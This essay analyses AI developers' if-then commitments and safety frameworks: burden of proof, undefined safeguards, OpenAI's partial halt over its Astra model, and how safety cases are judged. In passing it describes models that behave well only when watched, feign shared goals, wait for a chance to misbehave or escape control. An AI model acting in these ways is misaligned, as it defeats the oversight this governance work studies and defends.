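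In the earlier example, a model that did not trigger the easy test still had a 0.8 percent chance of having the dangerous capability. An if-then commitment would let the developer continue on that result. A limit of 1 in 100,000 is much stricter, because the developer would also have to show that, if the model did have the capability, the chance of a catastrophe was below about 1 in 800. The developer would therefore need evidence about its safeguards from the beginning, even for models that had shown no dangerous skill on any test.

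Probably no one could have supplied such evidence. Wasil and colleagues describe a test in which a developer would have to tell apart two models that behave identically by examining their internal workings. One model follows instructions, while the other follows them only when there are signs that somebody is watching. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding from research into models' internal workings that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. Miotti concedes that experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". If a regulator had enforced the rule strictly, the rule would have acted as a ban until researchers learned how to show it.

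In the comparison with nuclear power, the American rule is that a reactor may add at most 0.1 percent to certain risks people already face. Miotti describes it as requiring less than a 0.1 percent chance that a reactor raises cancer risks for people living nearby, and a footnote by Wasil and colleagues corrects a similar simplification in their own text. Engineers can check whether a reactor meets the rule because they understand how reactors fail. Karnofsky contrasts this with AI systems, for which he says nobody can yet do such calculations. Campos answers that nuclear engineers began estimating risks in the 1970s, when they understood accidents poorly, and improved with practice.

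In the discussion under Christiano's post, somebody suggested that the possibility of unknown dangers should be enough to shift the burden of proof. The reply, evidently Christiano's, was that nobody gets to "move the burden of proof by fiat", and that people who want governments or companies to act have to convince them. That is sound advice for campaigners, but it doesn't answer the critics' argument, which was about the rule governments ought to adopt. A rule can be right before officials accept it. Christiano hardly disputed the rule. He thought the safest course in an ideal world would be to pause immediately, and that a sufficiently competent state would already be regulating.

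In a reply under Campos's essay, Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but said this was "not my crux", meaning that his view did not depend on it. His view depended instead on a political forecast that passing imperfect rules now would make it easier to pass better ones later, and that AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators new opportunities. Campos expected the danger to arrive too soon for that. He asked for evidence that voluntary standards in any industry had become much more ambitious within five years. In aviation, this had happened over decades, after many crashes.

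Three years later, the record partly supports each of them. Legal rules followed the company policies more quickly than the history of aviation would suggest, but they still leave companies to set their own thresholds, the practice Campos wanted to replace.

A better answer is that an if-then commitment also puts the burden of proof on the developer, but only after the model reaches the tripwire. Christiano praised Anthropic's early notes on ASL-4 for requiring an affirmative case for safety, which he said would take new science. Company frameworks now commonly require a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The main disagreement is whether developers must provide this proof before they build a powerful model, as critics want, or only after a test gives some reason for concern, which defenders accept.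 Waiting makes sense if the tests are reliable while models are still weak.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposed requiring developers to publish and justify every assumption behind their tests. One such assumption is that the testers have thought of all the ways the model could cause harm. Another is that a model that fails the test tasks could not manage the real ones. Others concern the future, such as that warning signs will appear well before the danger does. Outside experts would review each justification, and development would stop if they found any of them inadequate.

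Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify several of these assumptions for misuse, because testers only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. For models acting on their own, they currently see no way to justify them. Their rule could therefore halt development even if no one has found a dangerous model. This gives the critics' demand force, but it also makes the rule much harder to pass than an if-then commitment. In their later paper, Barnett and Thiergart admit that they have no adequate answer to what would ensure safety instead. They recommend outside audits, stronger security and much more cautious tripwires, with a halt that lasts until the developer can make a principled case for safety.

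### False reassurance

A tripwire can make matters worse if people mistake it for a solution. Campos thought the name "responsible scaling" encouraged this mistake, since it implies that a company can scale responsibly and will continue to do so. He wanted companies to call their policies voluntary safety commitments and to state prominently that they could not show the commitments were enough to manage catastrophic risks. Otherwise, he expected companies to lobby for the weak version and officials to accept it, because it seemed to spare them from choosing between safety and progress.

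Two sets of marks for the same company submissions show how this could happen. *AI Safety Policies*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gave Anthropic 82 percent and Google DeepMind 75 percent. Soares gave every company he reviewed an F, though he said some Fs were much higher than others. The centre checked the policies against the practices the British government had asked for, while Soares judged whether they were adequate to the danger. Both could be right, but an official who saw only the 82 percent might well conclude that Anthropic had the problem under control. Neither Soares nor Campos measured how officials reacted, so this part of the critics' case remained a prediction.

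Christiano conceded much of the critics' case. He agreed that a false sense of security would be harmful and that "responsible scaling policy" might be the wrong name. He also thought it reasonable to complain that a private company imposing a 1 percent risk of extinction was not behaving responsibly. METR had said from the start that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. In defense of the policies, Christiano argued that a specific promise is easier to criticize than a vague assurance. Campos's essay supports this, since Campos could object to METR's "majority" of graduates only because METR had written it down.

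The argument works less well for the parts a company has left blank, because a gap warns people only if they notice it. Hubinger wanted every policy to say explicitly that nobody yet knew how to demonstrate the safety of a model that might be capable of taking over. Anthropic's policy did say something like this, but one commenter under Hubinger's post found it in a parenthesis, which said that affirmative evidence of safety was "generally not possible today". The commenter thought readers might assume the missing research would take months when it could take a decade.

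Supporters also risked defending a weak policy by pointing to the ambitious one it might become, a pattern Campos had already complained about. Christiano estimated that a very good policy, effectively implemented, might reduce the risk tenfold. When a commenter called this wild, he evidently replied that he was imagining international regulation as well. The commenter had estimated that even a strong international treaty would lower the risk only from about 60 to 50 percent. After the reply, the commenter moved a little toward Christiano's view but still expected far less than a tenfold reduction. Both estimates rested only on judgment.

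### Stopping first

Some critics thought even a perfect tripwire would have been in the wrong place. Soares thought any technical progress toward AI smarter than humans already carried an unacceptable risk, and wanted to halt it indefinitely. He would have reversed the commitment, so that a developer promised not to scale further unless it really needed to, and listed in advance the conditions that would show such a need.

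Soares was also skeptical of affirmative safety. He doubted that regulators could judge whether researchers had made progress on controlling AI. He considered recommending that developers prove they understood their models before scaling, but mostly decided against it because a regulator would find the rule hard to apply and it might get in the way of a complete halt. Soares and Wasil both rejected the companies' approach, but they disagreed about whether a developer should be able to earn permission to continue.

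Hubinger challenged the people calling for a pause to say when it would end. If they had a condition in mind, he argued, they should ask companies and governments to write it into their policies. If they wanted a permanent stop, he sympathized but thought it unrealistic, because companies and governments give up future gains more readily than present ones. The challenge was fair to anyone who wanted a pause of a fixed length, but less fair as a contrast with his own proposal, which did not specify the equivalent condition for the most dangerous models. Neither he nor the advocates of a pause could say what evidence would make it safe to resume, and they disagreed about whether to stop before or after the alarm.

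Christiano thought a lasting, well-enforced worldwide pause that also covered the production of some computer chips would reduce the risk more than company policies could. But if only Western countries stopped training large models while chip production continued, he thought other developers might catch up, possibly in places with weaker rules, and progress might be faster when training resumed. This answers the case for a unilateral pause, but Soares and Miotti also wanted controls on computing power. His main objection to their proposal was that the world would not agree to it without much clearer evidence of danger.

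By 2025, some people thought that evidence had arrived. Under a proposal for "retroactive" if-then commitments, companies would act as if they had made their promises several years earlier, and keep them. A company in 2020 might have promised to pause if AI models deceived people, behaved in ways that looked misaligned or pretended to share their developers' goals. Models have since done all of these things or come close. Because nobody knows what the right safeguards are, companies would have to pause at least until safety researchers agreed on them, and then implement them fully.

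As the proposal points out, behavior that would have seemed alarming five years earlier can seem ordinary once models show it and nothing terrible follows, and a company that writes its thresholds as it goes may be tempted to keep them just ahead of its models. But anyone who writes a hypothetical 2020 promise today already knows what models can do, and can pick the conditions that lead to the conclusion they want. Those conditions might also have been poor ones, since a model that feigns agreement in an artificial test may be nowhere near able to cause a catastrophe. A company can avoid hindsight by publishing its condition before it knows the result, but in 2023 Anthropic had not yet written its condition for ASL-4.

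## Whether a warning works when the required safeguards are undefined

In 2023 Miotti and Hubinger agreed that nobody knew how to make the most dangerous future models safe. Miotti took this as a reason to reject if-then commitments. Hubinger thought a company could leave the required safeguards undefined and stop when it reached that point. Which view is right depends on what a company has promised to do while the safeguards are still undefined, and company policies differ a good deal on this.

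### Four kinds of promise

Some companies name the safeguards before anyone needs them, as OpenAI does for its High level in biology. A model at that level needs security controls "meeting High standard", and OpenAI must also have protections against misuse of the same standard before it releases the model. An appendix lists examples separately for malicious users, misaligned models and security. Staff who read it in April 2025 could start building the safeguards before any model reached the level.

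A company can also leave the safeguards undefined and promise to stop until it has them. METR suggested this in 2023 for capabilities that would need protection far beyond anything then available, such as the ability to automate AI research or bring about human extinction. The necessary scientific advances might take a long and unpredictable time, so a policy "might commit to an indefinite pause in such circumstances".

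OpenAI adopted a firmer version in 2025. For each of the three areas it tracks (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself), it promised to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The 2025 commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the responses to Critical thresholds were "not yet specified". The safeguards were unspecified, but the halt is also a response. Read literally, the promise lets development resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it hasn't built them. OpenAI's general rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development closes most of this loophole.

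Other promises put off defining the safeguards until a stated moment. Anthropic made one about ASL-4 in its first policy, and never defined that level in detail. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models lag behind the best, contains a milder example. Before using a model that can automate AI research, even internally, a company would need a safety case and would "publish a plan to ensure that alignment techniques keep pace" with capabilities. The template is more definite about chemical and biological weapons, for which it suggests refusals or filters and enough security to stop most cybercriminals. It is vaguer about cyberattacks, where the company should study the danger and "consider adopting requirements".

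METR backs all of these with a commitment to halt development and deployment if the company cannot rule out a dangerous capability and lacks the safeguards. The halt lasts until the safeguards are in place. The company must also halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting its tests that its security is adequate, and that halt lasts until it can.

The loosest arrangement lets the company decide what to do after the warning. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would then "formulate a response plan based on the analysis of the CCL and evaluation results". A CCL, or Critical Capability Level, is the company's term for a tripwire capability. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) added that the plan should take account of "the overall balance of benefits and risks". Under that wording, the company could settle for weaker safeguards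 if it thought a model was useful enough. Amazon's clause, quoted in METR's comparison of policies, is just as open: "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards".

Google DeepMind has since become more definite. By 2025, it planned to apply predetermined measures and might pause if those seemed insufficient, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025). The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), 3.1, dates from April 17, 2026. The company's web page about the framework now refers to preparing "proactive mitigation plans". An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed a higher security standard but found that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

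In METR's December 2025 comparison, all of the nine companies with capability thresholds except Amazon and xAI gave conditions for halting development. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, which leaves Meta to judge when mitigation has failed.

Most companies leave a good deal undefined. In December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them, and most used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like a pause. For models that might escape human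 control, they typically described open research questions. SaferAI concluded that this "deferred specification" limits what outsiders can assess before a danger appears.

Siméon Campos, whose 2023 essay criticized these policies, helped write the study, and its criteria follow a scheme he and others had proposed, so low marks were likely. SaferAI also scored only what companies had published, and some may have more detailed private plans. Those plans might help a company respond to a warning, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was following them.

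### What a six-month warning is worth

Suppose a test warns a company six months before its models gain a dangerous capability, but the safeguards take eighteen months to build. The company can either pause development for the other twelve months or spend them with a dangerous model and inadequate safeguards. The warning is equally good in both cases, so the outcome depends only on the company's default response when safeguards aren't ready.

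Now suppose that nobody knows what the safeguards are. They could take 6, 18 or 48 months, and each is equally likely. The company will then be 0, 12 or 42 months short, or 18 on average. Suppose also that, whatever its policy says, the company will tolerate a stop of only nine months before pressure from investors or competitors makes it give up. (All these figures are invented.)

| Time to build the safeguards | Shortfall | Time stopped | Time exposed |
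|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| 18 months | 12 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 48 months | 42 months | 9 months | 33 months |
| Average | 18 months | 6 months | 12 months |

The company abandons the stop in two cases out of three. If it had kept its promise to the end, it would have stopped for an average of 18 months with no exposure, whereas with no promise it could have been exposed for all 18. Even a promise that the company abandons after nine months removes a third of the exposure, if work on the safeguards then continues at the same pace. That work may well slow down, since the company no longer needs the safeguards to carry on.

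So Hubinger was right that a tripwire can work without a defined response. If the stop is automatic and the company keeps to it, nobody is exposed, however long the safeguards take. Miotti's objection is stronger against a company that has not promised to stop, or whose promise nobody believes.

Leaving the safeguards undefined makes the promise harder to believe. A company that knows it must wait twelve months can budget for the delay and tell its investors when it will end. With an open-ended stop, the expected remaining wait may not shrink as time passes. After nine months without safeguards, the company in the example can rule out the shortest case. The remaining wait is either 3 months or 33, which averages 18, the same as on the first day, although the company has already given up nine months of development.

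In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), a talk to security researchers, METR's policy director, Chris Painter, said it was "quite likely" that developers would feel pressure to break their own red lines because somebody else was breaking theirs. METR's escape clause allows for that, but Painter wanted clearer terms. He asked what would count as calling for government intervention, and whether a company should have to tell the public exactly why the risk had become so high. He most wanted to avoid companies pretending they still had the risk under control. If several of them admitted they didn't, he hoped governments would impose the limits on everyone.

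A company can also avoid a long stop by deciding that its model hasn't reached the threshold. Painter feared that companies would make "half-spirited efforts at justifying their inability" when their models were capable of harm. Leaving the safeguards undefined adds to the temptation, because a company that admits its model has a dangerous capability commits itself to a stop of unknown length.

So far, the law does little to strengthen the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small compared with what a leading company would lose by pausing for nine months. It would also be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards.

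Leaving the safeguards undefined also prevents a company from starting work on them before the warning, which matters even if the company is certain to stop. If it knew which safeguards it needed and that they take eighteen months, it could start early. A head start of three months would cut the shortfall from twelve months to nine, which the company in the example would tolerate, and a head start of a year would remove it.

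OpenAI faces this problem with AI that improves itself. It says that by the time a model reaches the High level, the company will need to have made "significant progress" on the investments in safety research, operations and security that will be needed at the Critical level. But the only safeguards it requires at the High level are security controls. Beyond security, staff have to guess what that progress should involve.

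The warning may also come later here. OpenAI gives two signs that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement, one leading and one lagging. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months, so that a generation of improvement takes about four weeks. If the company noticed only the lagging indicator, its warning would come months after the capability had arrived, and the shortfall in safeguards would last longer than the time it took to build them.

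### OpenAI's halt rule in use

OpenAI's promise to halt first applied to a real case when the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It reached that conclusion on the night of August 6, 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI introduced stricter controls, including isolated testing environments, limits on network access, encryption and more monitoring. It paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet these controls, but did not halt all work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing down development until the right safeguards were in place.

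Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the rule. If a suspicion is enough to trigger it, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra until it had specified a Critical standard, but it halted only some. If the rule requires a firm finding, it did not apply until OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level, a decision it announced on September 1 along with a description of the safeguards. OpenAI could also argue that the controls it announced on August 7 were the missing specification, so work that met them could continue.

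The wording allows all three readings, but the first best fits the purpose of a tripwire. Karnofsky's main argument was that developers should act when they can no longer rule out a capability, because waiting for certainty uses up the time the warning was meant to provide.

OpenAI did stop some valuable work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) said that a significant number of Astra workloads and the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trial and error) were still on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

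The halt rule accounts for only part of this. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In its September 1 announcement, OpenAI linked that pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. That embarrassing accident may have done as much to stop the training as the written halt rule did.

On August 28 OpenAI restarted the large training run after setting new safety and security requirements for it. Four days later it said that a model with Astra's abilities needed safeguards that would "robustly prevent" malicious users from using it to attack well-protected critical systems, and that would detect and contain dangerous actions the model took without permission. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3, 27 days after the first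 public warning.

In the terms of the invented example, the shortfall was short enough for the company to tolerate. One likely reason is that defining the safeguards for one level had given OpenAI a head start on the next. It had released its first model with High cyber capabilities in February and had strengthened its safeguards with each launch since. Much of what it added for Astra extended methods it already used, such as training the model to refuse, screening requests and monitoring the model's reasoning.

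The speed may also reflect low requirements, since a company that writes them after the alarm knows what it can achieve quickly and may be tempted to require no more than that. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that it did this, but nobody can check Astra's safeguards against an earlier Critical standard because OpenAI had never written one. On September 28, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

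The episode also suggests that developers have options between stopping work and leaving themselves exposed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company paused each workload only until that workload complied with the new safeguards. It also required new Astra models to pass an alignment test and spend a period in restricted use before staff could use them widely for coding. In 2023, METR had similarly suggested that the developer of a model able to copy itself and survive on the internet could restrict the model to extremely secure settings, pause development, or do both.

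A company can keep up a partial stop for longer because it costs less, but a partial stop protects people only if the developer already knows which precautions cover the danger. OpenAI knew a lot about isolating computer systems. Nobody knows as much about safeguards for the capabilities METR had in mind when it wrote of an indefinite pause, so Astra's 27 days are weak evidence of what a company would do if the safeguards needed new science.

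### Reasons to leave the details until later

Defenders have a serious reason not to name every safeguard years ahead. The details may turn out to be wrong, and a company committed to them would then spend money and time on the wrong protection.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of this argument. For models at its High cyber level, OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment", but the break-in happened during testing. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. So a company that specified its safeguards in advance had misjudged where the danger was, as defenders of waiting would predict.

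Yet OpenAI evaluated the safeguards it was then using on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. It had not applied them to the tests. A rule requiring them on every run with access to tools would have taken money and a decision, but no scientific advance. The argument for waiting is strong when nobody has invented the safeguard, but much weaker when a company already has it and needs to specify where it must be used.

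Some researchers have tried to name measures early for a much less familiar danger. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out two thresholds for AI that does AI research, and four measures that developers should have ready by the time AI reaches them. The researchers held a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, government policy and civil society, and agreed on both the thresholds and the measures.

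A company reaches Threshold One when it would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand the details of training and testing that matter for safety, even if AI does most of the work. They should also be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, for instance by starting a training run without permission.

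Threshold Two concerns AI agents that can quickly improve themselves or other systems, for example within a year, to the point where they could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. It covers only improvement that needs little human help and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By the time agents reach this threshold, developers should be promptly telling their governments about any catastrophic risks that emerge. They should also have security strong enough to keep well-funded attackers, dishonest staff and the AI systems themselves from taking critical software.

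These requirements mostly specify results and leave the methods open, and some give more guidance than others. A security team could start work now on detecting unauthorized training runs. It is much harder to say when staff "thoroughly understand" how their models came to be safe, so a company could claim success at almost any point. But little of this effort would be wasted if the forecast proved wrong, because a developer that can account for its computing power and secure its software is better protected against many dangers, including ordinary theft.

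Clymer and colleagues also write that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. They don't explain this figure, and OpenAI's month of work on Astra shows that some measures take much less time. But if the figure is roughly right for the hardest measures, a six-month warning would leave a company at least eighteen months short, even if everyone had already agreed on the measures. A developer can't safely wait for a tripwire before starting on measures that take this long. Clymer and colleagues therefore call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and want the work to start now.

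Clymer and colleagues propose safeguards but no metric for Threshold Two, because they think the evidence that an acceleration is coming is hard to specify in advance. OpenAI has a threshold for AI self-improvement at the Critical level, with no safeguards to go with it. A complete if-then commitment for this danger would need both a measurable threshold and safeguards.

Extreme security presents a different difficulty, because experts have already named the target. Painter said many company policies use a scale of security levels published by the research organization RAND. Its third level should keep out criminal hackers, and the levels above it are meant to hold off governments. But Painter said people still disagreed about how far a company could resist a determined state, or for how long. He thought the strictest requirements, including convincing arguments that a company could control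 its models, might not be technically possible yet.

The burden of meeting the requirements also matters, especially to small companies. Painter said that a company could reach the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. Somebody had told him that meeting the security requirements might mean halting the research and moving everyone onto security.

Naming a safeguard, then, doesn't make it available. In the invented example, a company that learns exactly what it needs may find itself in the 48-month case. That is still worth knowing early, because the company can then decide whether to start at once, and others can try to make the safeguard cheaper, as Painter asked his audience to do.

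Like Karnofsky, Painter said that these policies draw people and money into security, because executives realize that inadequate security might delay their next model. He gave no figures, and he has an interest in the matter because he advises companies on such policies. His claim is still plausible, and it suggests a drawback of leaving the required safeguards undefined. Executives may worry just as much about a promise to stop until somebody finds suitable safeguards, but they can't work out from it whom to hire.

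Companies could define more of the required safeguards now. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion. Each practice behind that score is already in at least one company's framework, so companies could adopt them all without waiting for a better understanding of future models.

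The scores also partly support the defenders. Even this imaginary best company would score only 39 percent on analyzing and evaluating risk, compared with 75 percent on governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. SaferAI suggests that governance can borrow from other industries, while risk analysis may need methods that researchers are still developing. But the median governance score was only 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, even though a company can appoint one without knowing what its future models will do.

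## Who decides that the safeguards are enough, and by what standard

A company can build the safeguards it promised on time and still not know whether they are good enough. Suppose it has promised to put a filter in front of any model that can help people make biological weapons. It could keep that promise with a filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests or one that stops 99.99%. The company therefore also has to say what test the filter must pass and who will judge the results.

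Defenders and critics of if-then commitments disagree about how much of the standard a company must settle in advance. Defenders think that while the science is young, a company can reasonably promise to make a convincing case that its safeguards are enough when the time comes. Critics such as Campos object that a company which has never said how much risk it will accept can find almost any case convincing.

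### What a developer can argue about a capable model

Much of the later work on this question builds on *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). In its scheme, a safety case has to show that the chance of a catastrophe over a stated period is below an acceptable limit, for example 0.1 percent. The paper sorts the arguments a developer could use into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. A developer can no longer argue inability once capability tests show that a model can do the harmful thing. The other three are positive safety arguments.

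A developer can argue that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient by describing the restrictions on the model and showing that users can't get around them to cause a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues want the developer to assume that some users will pursue the best strategy available to them, so the evidence has to come from testers who are about as inventive as real attackers. A developer can make a similar argument about a model it doesn't trust by showing that the model could not cause a catastrophe under its restrictions even if it tried.

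A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could do great harm but reliably won't. The developer has to show that the model behaved well in a wide variety of tests, and that it will go on behaving well after release. That is difficult because users will put the model in situations the testers never tried. Some of the inputs that make a model misbehave may also be very rare. If one request in ten million sets off dangerous behavior, a test of 100,000 requests has about a 1 percent chance of including one. A product that handles a billion requests a day would meet about a hundred of them daily. (The figures are invented.)

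A model might also behave well in tests because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out would probably take fundamental research advances.

In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers that judge the model to be safe. The advisers must be at least as reliable as human decision-makers, and the developer must use a trustworthiness argument to show that the advisers give their honest best judgment. Deference therefore can't replace the research needed for trustworthiness arguments.

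Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on arguments from inability first, then control, then trustworthiness and finally deference as models became more powerful. They rated sixteen example arguments on how practical they were, how much confidence they could provide and how well they would work for very powerful models. None got full marks on all three.

Developers now have to combine these arguments for real models. For Astra, OpenAI needed an argument about the model's own behavior as well as one about abuse, since a model could attack systems on its own initiative, without a malicious user.

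Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who specialize in safety engineering, agree in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers should write safety cases, but think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written about cases that a developer would make to justify releasing a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case without that history can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a conclusion.

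A developer that waits for a capability test result before it starts writing the case will already have chosen its training data and methods. Feakins and colleagues would want the case to cover those choices, including whether the developer could have trained the model differently to limit its knowledge of weapons. If the developer kept no record of them, part of the evidence will be missing, however thoroughly it tests the finished model.

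### A pass mark, a duty to make a case, or no standard

The strictest promise a company can make in advance is to meet a measurable pass mark for its safeguards. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats this as the ideal. The company would pair each capability threshold with a safeguard threshold and show that meeting the safeguard threshold keeps the remaining risk below a stated limit. SaferAI gives the example of requiring that fewer than 1 percent of jailbreaks, or attempts to trick a model past its safeguards, succeed. In December 2025, none of the twelve companies scored above 10 percent for having anything like this.

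A pass mark of this kind is easy to check. If testers make 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 1 percent. Deciding whether 1 percent is low enough is harder. At a 1 percent success rate, an attacker who can make 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so the company also needs to say how many attempts a user gets before somebody notices. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a trick that works once may work every time for everyone who hears about it.

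Nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe by trial alone. To show with 95 percent confidence that it was below 0.1 percent, a developer would need about 3,000 deployments without a disaster. A risk figure for the whole system therefore has to come from an argument, though companies can set and test figures for its parts. The period each figure covers also matters. If a company renewed its safety case every three months for ten years, and each case allowed a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would be nearly 4 percent.

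Companies have made the most progress with security. Google DeepMind ties its capability thresholds to RAND's scale of security levels, and was one of only two companies that SaferAI gave any credit for a quantitative security standard. OpenAI has since given a figure for one of its newer safeguards, a monitoring system that, according to Constantin, should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Outsiders could understand this target and auditors could check it, but it covers only speed, so a monitor could meet it while missing half of the activity it should catch.

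A looser promise is to make a convincing case without specifying what it must contain. OpenAI's 2023 framework required "dependable evidence" about any model whose risk was Critical before safeguards were applied. The evidence had to show that the model was aligned well enough not to start a task at that level of danger unless explicitly told to. OpenAI did not explain what would make the evidence dependable. Anthropic's 2024 policy required an "affirmative case" for models able to automate AI research, which would identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic has since dropped that requirement.

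OpenAI's current framework, published in 2025, sets out more of the argument. For misuse, it names three aims: the model should resist jailbreaks, the company should detect harmful use, and only vetted users should get the riskiest access. It also lists five claims that could support a case about a misaligned model, such as that the model can't carry out severely harmful tasks on its own. SaferAI gave OpenAI 75 percent for misuse and 50 percent for misalignment, the highest marks of any company in each area, but described the misalignment claims as unmeasurable goals for the model's behavior. Staff can at least use the claims to decide which evidence to start collecting.

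Many commitments have no stated standard. Meta promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining moderate. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and declined to attach criteria for acceptable risk to them. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on setting a standard that safeguards against loss of control must meet. Google DeepMind's framework is typical in setting a fairly exact standard for protecting a model's weights but none for the model's own goals.

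Some standards also depend on what competitors do. SaferAI found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reserved the right to judge their safeguards by how much risk the company added to what others were already causing. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little risk if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards. That is reasonable for one company's decision, but if every company applied the rule, the most careless one would set the standard for all.

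### Whether a duty to make the case is enough for now

Defenders have a good explanation for leaving the standard open. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* (2023) modeled its AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels, but compared the company's position to "building the airplane while flying it". The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher AI Safety Levels cover systems that nobody has built.

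In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, expected the company to commit to writing a safety case for an ASL-4 model that met some high-level criteria. Bowman did not think the company would be able to say in advance which tests the model would have to pass. In the meantime, Bowman wanted it to keep a few detailed draft cases and choose research that would help complete them.

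Safety engineers offer the defenders some support. Clymer and colleagues recommended turning safety cases into hard standards where appropriate. Feakins and colleagues object that this would defeat the purpose of safety cases. British regulators adopted them because they preferred to set a goal and let each operator argue how its design met it. Britain's nuclear industry has used them formally since 1965. On this view, a company that promises a safety case without fixing its contents is following established practice.

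The comparison leaves out who reviews the safety case. A British nuclear operator submits its case to a regulator that can refuse permission and whose engineers know how reactors fail. When an AI company writes a case for its own executives, no regulator with that power or expertise reviews it.

Bowman's essay offers a good test of how much this matters. He called it the LeCun test, after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses fears of an AI catastrophe. In the test, another company adopts a copy of the policy as binding and puts someone in charge who thinks such fears are mostly nonsense. If the policy is good, outsiders should still be confident that the company will behave safely, or at least fail in "a very visible and accountable way". Bowman compared this to a company that doesn't expect a cyberattack but follows a common security standard anyway and gets some real protection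 from it.

A measurable pass mark does fairly well on this test. A skeptic may think the exercise is silly but still has to run the 300 jailbreak attempts, and if one in ten succeeds, the safeguards fail regardless of what the skeptic believes. The weakness is that a skeptic who cared little about the result could hire cheap or incompetent testers, so the policy would also have to specify who does the testing and for how long.

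The duty to make a convincing case works much less well if the skeptic is also the one who judges it. Asked for dependable evidence that a model is aligned, the skeptic might write two pages saying that it has always followed instructions and that the stories about hidden goals are far-fetched, and consider that enough. The skeptic wouldn't have to lie or break the rule, because what counts as "dependable" or "acceptable" depends on how seriously the reader takes the danger.

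A policy with no stated standard fails outright, because someone who sees no danger can decide that the existing safeguards are appropriate.

A company could also pass the LeCun test by promising to stop until every outside critic was satisfied. Bowman ruled out such solutions because he thought a clearly unwarranted pause would badly hurt the company and damage its credibility. Nobody has yet written a much less strict policy for the most dangerous capabilities that still passes the test.

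Requiring the company to publish its case, or to show it to outsiders who could reject it, would be an easier way to meet the second half of the test. Outsiders would then see that the skeptic's two pages were inadequate. The defenders' claim therefore holds up in a narrower form. While the science is young, a duty to make the case can be enough if somebody outside the company judges it. Outside review would also help when an executive takes the danger seriously but talks himself into a weak argument because a rival is about to release a model, which the LeCun test doesn't cover.

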